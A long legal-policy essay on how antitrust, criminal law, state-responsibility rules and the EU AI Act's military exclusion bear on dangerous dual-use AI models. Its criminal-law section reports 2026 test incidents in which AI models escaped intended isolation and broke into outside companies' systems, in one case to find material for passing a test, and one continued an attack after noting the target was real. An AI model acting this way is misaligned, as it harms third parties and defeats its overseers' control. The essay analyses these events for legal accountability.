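Article 346 TFEU is one of two explicit ways EU law allows member states to put defence ahead of competition. It lets a state take the measures it considers necessary to protect essential security interests connected with making or trading arms, munitions and war material. In 1999 the British government told British Aerospace not to notify the European Commission of the military side of its merger with GEC's Marconi defence business, and the Commission examined only the rest.

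Article 346 refers to a list of products that the member states drew up in 1958. The nearest entry to an AI model is "military electronic equipment". Measures that a state takes under the article also may not distort competition in products not intended for specifically military purposes, which makes the exception hard to rely on for dual-use products. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that Italy could not use the exception to buy helicopters without a tender, because their civilian use was certain and their military use only possible. In a 2012 Finnish case about test equipment, the court left more room to apply the exception to products specially designed or substantially modified for military purposes.

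In the grid case, the hospitals' version of the model would fall outside the exception. The army's version is harder to classify because a court might doubt that removing safeguards is a substantial modification. Further training on military data would strengthen the government's case.

The second exception is Article 21(4) of the EU Merger Regulation. Normally only the Commission can rule on the largest mergers, but a member state may still take appropriate measures to protect certain other interests, including public security. France could therefore block a foreign company from buying a French AI developer after the Commission had cleared the deal. It could not use Article 21(4) to allow a merger that the Commission had prohibited.

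The Commission checks that governments use the exception honestly. In February 2022 it found that Hungary had broken the rule by vetoing an Austrian insurer's purchase of the Hungarian businesses of Aegon, a Dutch rival. It doubted that the purchase threatened any fundamental interest of Hungarian society. A government could much more easily defend vetoing a takeover involving an AI model that could black out a neighbouring country.

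Changes to the ordinary merger test may make these exceptions less necessary. Global Relay's *A new era for EU Merger control?* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of April 2026 give companies more scope to defend mergers on grounds of industrial scale, resilience and innovation. The Commission planned to finish the guidelines by the end of the year, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. Two European AI developers could use the scale argument to justify a merger that put a military capability in fewer hands, but the Commission would still be judging the merger's effect on the market.

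### Chips, cloud and the ability to build a model

Competition authorities have more say over who can build a powerful model. Training one takes advanced chips and large data centres, and few companies supply them. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) points to the "near monopoly" of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in advanced semiconductors and the even stronger position of the Dutch company ASML in the machines that print them. A decision on a merger involving such a supplier can affect every developer.

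Nvidia tried to buy Arm, a British chip designer that licenses its designs to many of Nvidia's competitors. The FTC sued in December 2021 to stop the purchase, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken those competitors, and Nvidia gave up two months later. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority could examine national security as well as competition because a minister had used a specific legal power to order it to do so.

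The EU can also act without waiting for a merger. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties in advance on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) describes investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should count as gatekeepers, and proceedings on whether Google must give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones as its own and share search data with competitors. The paper concludes that the act may become one of the EU's most consequential tools for governing AI, because the act shapes the conditions in which companies develop AI.

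That conclusion is plausible for the market as a whole, but these measures tend to increase the number of developers. An authority that makes cloud computing cheaper for small companies helps those building hacking tools as well as those building medical software. It could block a merger between the last two developers of a dangerous model, but it could not ensure that there was only one such developer, or none. More suppliers of advanced chips would also mean governments had more companies to monitor when they try to control exports. Competition law can therefore change how many actors can acquire hard power, but it does not determine which of them should have it.

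### Could rival laboratories agree to withhold a capability?

AI companies might try to settle that question among themselves by agreeing not to release a dangerous capability. A company that withholds its own model, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview, runs little risk under competition law. The risk is greater when rivals promise one another to do the same.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn a narrow class as illegal "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause in developing models has that form, since the companies agree to stop making something their customers want.

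The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and much higher if the companies have a formal agreement. It is somewhere in between if each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

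Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside the transaction. But a company would have to go through years of litigation to find out.

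An agreement to withhold one capability would be narrower than a pause. If the companies withheld the ability to attack industrial control systems, for example, customers would keep everything else, so the companies could present the agreement as a product safety standard. That would improve their chances under competition law, but some of the customers who lost the capability would have legitimate uses for it, such as firms that test power stations for weaknesses.

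European law offers a possible justification in Article 101(3) TFEU, which allows restrictive agreements that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The companies must prove that their agreement meets all four conditions. A 2021 case shows why authorities are wary. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three carmakers had also agreed to hold back a technology, but theirs would have protected the public.

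Existing protections in the United States mainly cover research and information sharing. Felstead's March article describes the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees qualifying joint ventures review under the rule of reason and limits damages. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share cyber threat information for security purposes. Two laboratories could use it to warn each other about a newly discovered attack, but it does not permit them to agree on what to sell.

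The issue reached court in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, relying almost entirely on such public statements. The complaint treats the waiver request as proof that the companies knew the risk, and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. The alleged injury is that subscribers would get less for their money, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI slowdown*. Public calls for cooperation are weak evidence of a binding agreement, but the case shows that a safety proposal can quickly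 lead to a claim for treble damages.

Officials had little sympathy for an exemption. Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, because regulation could protect them from new rivals (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Critics of corporate power agreed, and Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*). The suspicion is reasonable because many versions of a pause would give the leading companies time and preserve their lead.

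The antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that weighing lost competition against safety was "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for public comments on new ones in February 2026. Even the free-market group CEI used the consultation to ask for guidance on AI safety and security. Until new guidelines appear, a company can ask the Department of Justice whether it intends to sue over a specific plan. The department's answer, called a business review letter, does not bind private plaintiffs.

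The safest course is for a government to require the restraint. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, as Felstead notes, and US law generally protects rivals who lobby together for such a statute. The US government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which is separate from that act's compulsory orders. The president or a delegated official must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Officials supervise the process, and the agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it. A company that follows the agreement can use that as a defence against an antitrust claim.

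Section 708 could plausibly apply to a model that threatens power grids, since the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. But the section's best-known uses were meant to increase supply. Shipping companies agreed to provide vessels for military transport, and manufacturers and distributors coordinated medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An agreement to withhold a capability would be a new use, and the government sponsoring it might want an exception for its own army.

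## What police and security agencies can and cannot reach

Criminal law applies to a company whatever its market share, so being small does not protect the company in the grid case. But police and prosecutors can act only where there is a crime to pursue, and owning a model that could cut off a foreign country's power is not normally a crime. In 2026 several AI models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and even then it was hard to say who, if anyone, had committed an offence.

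### What a prosecution needs

A prosecutor generally has to prove that a person did something the law forbids, with the state of mind the offence requires. Someone who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's coat by mistake is not a thief, because theft requires dishonesty. Even attempt and conspiracy require someone who means to commit the crime. The court also needs jurisdiction over the offence, and in practice the police have to get hold of the suspect.

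The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it an offence to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). "Protected computer" covers almost any machine connected to the internet. Under Britain's equivalent, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the offender must intend to gain access to a program or data and must know that the access is unauthorised (HSF Kramer, *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox*, 2026).

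Some laws also cover hacking tools. Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program if the supplier intends it to be used for a computer offence or believes it is likely to be. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, are expected to outlaw tools designed or adapted primarily for such offences, with an exemption for authorised testing. A company that sells hospitals a general-purpose model for maintenance neither intends such use nor believes it likely, and crime is not the model's primary purpose.

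Legislators can ban possession of an object if they can define it. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 forbids anyone to hold biological agents of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. That test works for anthrax because no hospital needs enough of it to make a weapon. It would fail in the grid case because the hospitals have a good peaceful reason to use the same model weights as the army.

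### The 2026 test incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards and meant to keep the models off the internet. They reached it anyway and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a warning about "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models.

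Anthropic then searched its own records. It reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems, and it later disclosed a fourth incident. According to Anthropic, the model had been told in all four cases that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Cohen and colleagues note that two of the first three victims had not detected the activity. Anthropic also missed the fourth incident in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. Police usually learn of a break-in from the victim, so without the company's disclosure they might never have heard of these incidents.

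ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration when it disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company, and that Google made a similar disclosure. By contrast, AISI, the British testing institute, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI said that no harm resulted.

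### Who intended the access?

A model is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant. Prosecutors need a human being, or a company whose employees' acts and intentions count as its own. A model's written reasoning does not count as the intention of either. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but continued the attack on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise. A prosecutor might use a similar note by an employee as evidence of that employee's intent, but the model's note is evidence of how the model behaves and little evidence of what anyone at Anthropic wanted.

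If the people running a test believed that everything in it was simulated, they did not intend to enter a stranger's computer. That mistake probably defeats a charge under section 1 of the British act and under the CFAA's main access offences. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) takes the same view of section 1 in the OpenAI incident. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News that, under American law, hacking a website is an offence only if the person does it knowingly.

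AISI's staff could not claim that they thought the model was offline, but letting a model use the internet is different from intending it to attack someone there. Section 3 of the British act covers people who are reckless about whether they impair a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing to it is unauthorised. A charge would probably need evidence that someone expected the attack and let it happen.

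Cohen and colleagues think American law gives prosecutors more room. One offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They argue that switching off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the outside could be reckless. But recklessness in this offence concerns the damage, so the prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional.

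The precedents they cite do not remove that difficulty. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program he had written to enter other people's machines, and it copied itself across university, government and military computers. An appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had intended the access, even though he had not intended the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a software update that Porsche had deliberately sent to a car and that had damaged the car's system. OpenAI's staff deliberately ran a test, which is not the same as deliberately sending models into Hugging Face.

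A prosecutor's best evidence is what OpenAI knew before the attack. In late May, about six weeks earlier, one of its teams had seen a model gain internet access it was not allowed to have. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of what the models had been doing, and the tests resumed. American courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it, but they are less settled on whether a prosecutor may combine what different employees knew and attribute it all to the company. On the published facts, this looks more like poor communication than deliberate ignorance, though a prosecutor with the internal messages might see it differently.

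Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying such models have "gone rogue", because the phrase shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are right about responsibility, but carelessness alone is not an offence under either statute. A lawyer quoted by ABC News compared the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. That comparison fits a civil negligence claim better than a hacking charge.

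British law may have no offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm, according to Mishcon de Reya. Legislators have filled similar gaps in other areas, for example by making dangerous driving an offence even when the driver doesn't intend to hit anyone. Until they do so for such releases, the outcome depends on how courts extend older offences, and a practitioners' guide in Just Security says it is uncertain how prosecutors and courts will respond.

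### Investigations and lawsuits

PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that Hugging Face alerted the FBI. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Prosecutors can proceed without a victim's support, but a victim's public statement that there was no malicious intent makes intent harder to prove.

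By late September the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation of any of the incidents. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested at a Senate hearing that the bureau would pursue people who created models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the 2026 tests would meet that standard. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law, but had no plans to regulate the technology.

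Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) point out that this means enforcing existing statutes, and that the order otherwise relies on voluntary cooperation, including over testing before release. Only Congress can change what prosecutors have to prove in these cases.

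State attorneys general did more, using civil law. Alabama's joined a multistate letter to OpenAI, then subpoenaed the company on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) in an inquiry concerning the state's consumer protection laws (MLex, 2026). Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). At the federal level, there are reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Senator Josh Hawley also opened a congressional inquiry into OpenAI (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

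California went furthest and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an activity that endangers the community. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly reported 27 incidents (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026).

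The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court found 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The requests for an injunction and for the profits from the alleged practices matter more. An injunction could have a judge supervise OpenAI's testing, which is the closest any of these cases comes to regulation. But it would be based on danger to the public in California, which doesn't cover danger to a foreign country's power grid.

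None of these actions is a criminal case, but a statement published by the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, mentions a criminal investigation of OpenAI in Florida over a fatal shooting. Victims of the test incidents could also sue under the CFAA, and Cohen and colleagues think recklessness or foreseeability might support a claim. But plaintiffs must still show a violation of the act, and the act does not allow claims for negligently designed software.

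### Foreign states and authorised operations

In the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign of 2025, which used Claude, the attackers meant to break in, so there is little doubt about the act or the intent. But police cannot reach suspects whose own government employs or protects them.

In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, over a series of operations that included cutting off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The indictment named the officers, described their work in detail and made foreign travel risky for them, but Russia did not hand them over. An indictment like this is useful mainly as a public accusation backed by evidence.

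A state can also make its own operations lawful at home. The CFAA does not prohibit lawfully authorised activity by US intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and a separate statute affirms the American military's authority to conduct cyber operations. In Britain, a minister can authorise acts abroad under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which removes liability under British law. The same operation may still be a serious crime in the country it hits, and there may be no court that both governments accept to decide whether the officer responsible is a criminal.

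Private companies may soon share this protection. A US government memo creates a programme in which private firms carry out cyber operations on the government's behalf. According to an analysis in Just Security, nothing in the memo excludes AI, and the administration is probably open to operations by AI agents. A participating company would want written authority, because the CFAA's exemption names government agencies and not their contractors. It would also want to know whether that authority covers a model that strays from its assigned target, as the models in the 2026 tests did.

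### Security agencies and the Super Intelligence Force

Intelligence agencies can gather information and warn likely victims before a crime occurs, and some can also disrupt an operation. Police can disrupt operations too. In December 2023, a court allowed the FBI to remove malicious software from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers were using. The order covered the hijacked routers and gave the FBI no authority over who could develop hacking tools.

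Security agencies' powers give them little control over a domestic AI developer. American surveillance law lets the government compel some communications companies to hand over foreign targets' messages. Those messages might reveal who is misusing a model, but this law does not let the government inspect the model or approve its sale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice and helps victims of cyberattacks, but it is not a regulator. A developer may let an agency test its model, but can usually refuse unless another law requires the test.

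Developers often benefit from cooperating with a security agency, which can tell them which spies are trying to steal their model weights. But the agency may also want to use the model in its own operations, and because it works largely in secret, outsiders cannot easily check whether it put that interest ahead of protecting the public.

President Donald Trump, who had resisted calls for greater oversight, announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. The director's office coordinates the American intelligence agencies and does not license products. A presidential task force can share information among agencies and push them to use powers they already hold, which might have helped someone notice sooner that several laboratories had the same testing problem. It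 would need statutory authority to require a licence or enter a company's premises.

### When a company's conduct becomes a state's

International law mainly binds states, so a foreign government with a complaint about a private company has to connect that company to a state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, described the possible connections in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat their main rules as customary law, which binds states without their signature.

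| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A state organ, such as an army or ministry | The army uses a model it bought to attack a grid |
| 5 | A body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A statute lets a company run cyber operations for the state |
| 8 | Anyone acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | An agency tells a company which network to attack |
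| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government endorses a company's attack and keeps it going |

Article 8 is the most disputed. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for all the abuses of the Contra rebels, although it had financed, trained and equipped them. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A war crimes tribunal used a looser test in 1999, but the International Court declined to adopt it for state responsibility in 2007. Under the stricter test, calling a hacking group "state-sponsored" does not settle whether the state is legally responsible for its attacks. Buying a company's model does not make the state responsible for everything else the company does.

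A state remains responsible for its organs and for bodies with governmental authority even if they exceed their instructions. This rule, in Article 7, predates AI agents, but it should prevent a government from disowning an attack because its army's model picked the wrong target. The AISI test is a mild example. AISI is part of the British government, so its staff's actions in running the test count as Britain's conduct, even if the model reached a computer abroad. Britain would be in breach only if that conduct also violated an obligation to the other state, which is doubtful if there was no harm.

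A state may also have a duty to stop private actors from causing serious harm across its borders. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, the tribunal's final decision in 1941 held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of 44 British sailors because it had failed to warn ships about mines in its waters. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

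Governments disagree about whether this duty applies to computer networks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an unofficial but influential study of international law and cyber operations, concludes that it does, and states including Germany and the Netherlands agree. The United States and Britain have said they do not see enough state practice to establish it as a binding rule. A UN group of government experts included a similar but voluntary commitment in a 2015 list of norms.

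Even the broader reading would do little about a capability that nobody has used. Under it, a state must take reasonable steps against harm it knows about, so a government that learned that a laboratory's models were attacking a neighbour's hospitals would have to intervene. The Commission's separate 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm go further, as they would require states to authorise hazardous activities in advance and consult their neighbours. But those articles concern harm through physical consequences, such as those of dams and chemical plants, and it is unclear whether a badly contained AI test qualifies.

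### Would prosecuting individuals be enough?

There is a reasonable argument for Patel's position. Breaking into a computer is already a crime whatever tool the intruder uses, so the law can punish the people who cause harm and leave lawful developers alone. Executives would also have to serve a prison sentence themselves, whereas their company can treat a fine as a business cost. The prospect of prison may already be affecting behaviour, since Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and why.

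Criminal law works best against people the police can arrest. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. A hospital technician in the grid case who used the model to break into a competitor's network would face a similar risk, as would an employee who copied the model's weights. Arresting the employee would not recover copies already sent abroad, but the fear of arrest might prevent the theft.

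The company's managers built the model, tested it under supervision and sold it to lawful customers, so prosecutors have nothing to charge them with. A new offence of recklessly releasing a dangerous system might cover a test like OpenAI's, but these managers have kept the weights on their own computers and left the hospitals' safeguards on. Jailing them would require a law against the capability itself, and their government, which is also their customer, has little reason to pass one.

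If army officers used the model to cut the foreign country's power on their government's orders, their own courts would probably treat the operation as lawful. The foreign country could charge them and wait for them to travel. The 2020 American indictment is a discouraging precedent because the security firm Mandiant attributed a later power cut in Ukraine, in October 2022, to the same GRU unit.

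## Military and national security exclusions in AI laws

A statute written for AI could do more about the company in the grid case than competition law or criminal law, because it can impose duties on a developer before anyone breaks a rule or gets hurt. For example, the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models create, and the European Commission can fine developers that fail to. But the Act does not cover military use.

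The AI Act excludes military and national security uses partly because the EU can legislate only on subjects that its treaties assign to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list two treaty powers behind the Act, over the internal market and over data protection. Neither is an obvious basis for regulating how an army uses its weapons. There is also a political reason, since national governments vote on EU laws and few of them want EU officials supervising their armed forces and intelligence services.

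### Article 2(3) and Recital 24

The EU AI Act's exclusion is in Article 2(3), which has three parts. The first says that the Act does not apply in areas outside EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security, no matter whom a state entrusts with the work. The second excludes an AI system that someone places on the market, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third excludes foreign systems not on the EU market whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes, such as an ally's software that sends target lists to a European headquarters.

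A company "places a system on the market" when it first supplies the system in the EU as part of its business, whether or not customers pay. Remote access counts as supply. A company "puts a system into service" when it supplies the system for first use, or starts using the system itself, for the system's intended purpose.

The military exclusion in the EU AI Act applies only when a system's purpose is "exclusively" military. If a company sells the same camera software to an air force and an airport, the Act applies. The exclusion also operates only "in so far" as the purpose is military, so the Act can cover one use of a system and not another. It makes no difference whether an army modifies a civilian product or uses it unchanged.

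It also does not matter who uses the AI. In one of the Commission's examples, a private firm uses live facial recognition on behalf of an intelligence agency, and the Act does not apply. By the same logic, soldiers who help the police look for a burglar are doing police work, and the Act covers the AI they use for it.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act explains why the Act excludes AI used for military, defence or national security purposes. (A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.) For both exclusions, it cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state alone. For military and defence purposes, it also cites public international law as the "more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force. For national security purposes, it adds the operational needs of the work and each country's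 own rules. An intelligence agency that monitors people at home in peacetime therefore answers mainly to national law, which may be strict or lax.

The recital also explains what happens when a system's use changes, even temporarily.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use, and only the army uses it | No | Nobody |
| The police start using that military system | Yes, to the police use | The police force |
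| A company sells one system for military and civilian use | Yes, but not to the army's own use | The company |
| The army adopts a civilian system | Not to the army's use | The company, for its civilian sales |

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act mentions only AI systems, while the Act's research exemption mentions both systems and models. A model is the trained component, and a system is a product built with it. The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, so on a literal reading those duties would still apply to a developer whose only customer was an army. A government would probably reply that the first part of Article 2(3) protects its national security powers in any case.

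### Defence, national security, public security and law enforcement

The EU AI Act covers policing but excludes national security, so whether it applies to an AI system can depend on which of the two the system is used for. The Act defines law enforcement as preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, which includes protecting the public from threats to "public security". That phrase sounds similar to national security, and the EU's Court of Justice has had to distinguish the two.

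The EU Court of Justice's main ruling on national security is *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), about French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. The Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including by preventing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. The threat must be serious, and either present or foreseeable. Public security, by contrast, concerns the general and permanent risk of crime and disorder, even when the crimes are grave. The Court allowed a state facing a serious threat to national security to order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time, but did not allow this for fighting crime. In other cases it has held that road safety and the running of the courts are not national security.

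Defence is narrower, since it concerns armed forces and protection against armed attack, but the Court has not treated it as entirely outside EU law. In *Kreil* (2000), it ruled that Germany's ban on women in almost all military posts involving weapons breached EU law. The AI Act therefore needed an explicit exclusion to ensure that it would not apply to armed forces.

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that the Court's distinction between public and national security will work for AI products. One EU law defines public security partly by threats to the population's survival and to military interests, which could equally describe national security. Only the timing and seriousness of the threat then separate the two, and a company cannot know either when it designs a system it will sell years later.

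Vogiatzoglou also argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net*. The Court held in that case that EU law still applies when a state requires private companies to act for national security, whereas the Act excludes such activity regardless of who carries it out. This objection may be weaker than it looks, because the Court was interpreting the scope of an existing privacy law, and nothing obliged the EU to give its new AI law the same scope.

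### Three test cases

Suppose the company in the grid case is European. If it sold one system to both hospitals and the army, it would have to comply with the Act. But it sells two versions, and if it supplies the army's version for military purposes only, it can argue that this version is a separate system covered by the exclusion. Both versions use the same weights, however, and the company still has duties as the developer of a model on the civilian market.

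If the model is among the most capable, those duties include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public safety. The Act measures these risks at the EU level, so a blackout outside the EU may not count. A model that can cut off a foreign grid can probably cut off a European one too, so the company would find it hard to leave this ability out of its assessment. But it might satisfy the Act by improving the safeguards on the hospitals' version without changing the army's.

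Border-surveillance software is harder to classify because both police and armies can use it. For example, a system might monitor a border through cameras and drones and alert a patrol when it detects people. The Act applies when border police use this system to catch smugglers, but not when the army uses it to watch for an invasion. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the EU border agency Frontex is within the Act's scope.

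A government might also describe migration as a threat to national security. Since 2021, Poland, Lithuania and Latvia have accused Belarus of pushing migrants over their borders as a form of attack. A hostile state's campaign fits the Court's idea of national security better than ordinary irregular migration does. But in 2022 the Court ruled that Lithuania could not use a state of emergency over mass arrivals to effectively deprive people of any chance to apply for asylum. The Court would probably also want specific evidence before it let a government exempt a border system from the AI Act.

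Winning that argument would not change much yet, because software that detects people at borders generally belongs to the Act's "high-risk" category, whose main duties have not started. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the Act's July 2026 amendments, legislators postponed these duties for this group from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The guide lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 2(3).

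The third case is a general-purpose model that a defence contractor later adapts for targeting. The original developer has duties under the Act because it sold the model for civilian use. The contractor trains the model on military imagery and sells the result only to armies, so the exclusion covers the adaptation, the resulting system and its use. If the contractor later offers the system to police for tracking suspects' cars, the Act applies to that product.

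### Arguments for and against the exclusion

Article 4(2) TEU gives the AI Act's military exclusion a firm legal basis, but does not fully explain why it is so broad. The EU has used its internal market powers in defence before, for example in a 2009 directive on how governments buy military equipment, so it might have been able to set some rules for companies that sell military AI while leaving decisions about the use of force to governments.

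Secrecy is a more practical argument for the exclusion. The Act relies on technical documentation, registration and inspections, and a file describing when a missile-defence system fails would be valuable to an enemy. The Act does offer a possible compromise, because it lets police forces register high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. A similar arrangement might suit military logistics software, but armies would be much less willing to show a civilian regulator how they choose targets.

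Supporters of the exclusion also argue that the law of war suits weapons better than the Act does. This is convincing, because the Act tries to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas weapons are meant to do harm. Rules on whom a force may attack, and with what precautions, are more useful for weapons than product safety rules. The argument does not extend to peacetime surveillance.

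Critics mainly object that those who benefit from the exclusion also decide whether it applies. A ministry or company can classify a system as purely for national security, and Article 2(3) does not require them to notify a regulator. Vogiatzoglou sees a bad precedent in the Pegasus scandal, in which European governments used the spyware against journalists, politicians and others. The Commission, national authorities and the courts can reject a false classification, but only after someone finds out about the system.

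Vogiatzoglou points out that data protection law still applies if a national security system uses personal data that private companies collected. This could help someone whose messages or face the system has analysed. But an attack on a power grid may involve no personal data, in which case the law would not help.

Critics also complain that the exclusion puts nothing in the Act's place. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputes this in Besliu (2026), *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, saying that procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are "de facto mandatory". These standards probably catch faulty equipment, but they exist mainly to give the buyer a product that works, so a model bought to black out a neighbouring country could meet them if it did so reliably.

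The last objection is that military systems are later put to civilian use. The Act applies to even brief civilian use, but Besliu reports several reasons to doubt that this is enough. Developers may have trained a system on classified data, or on data that people never agreed to provide. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that regulators who see a system only once it enters civilian use can no longer fully examine how its makers built it. The new user also has to show that the system complies, and a police force that takes over an army's surveillance software may have no right to see the training data.

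The EU funds some of this development. The European Defence Fund has financed an €18 million project on AI for armed forces that have little data and a €13.5 million project on defending military networks. Companies in both projects also develop dual-use AI. No EU institution has the authority to track the systems after the projects end, and the Commission told Besliu that the fund's role is limited to research and development.

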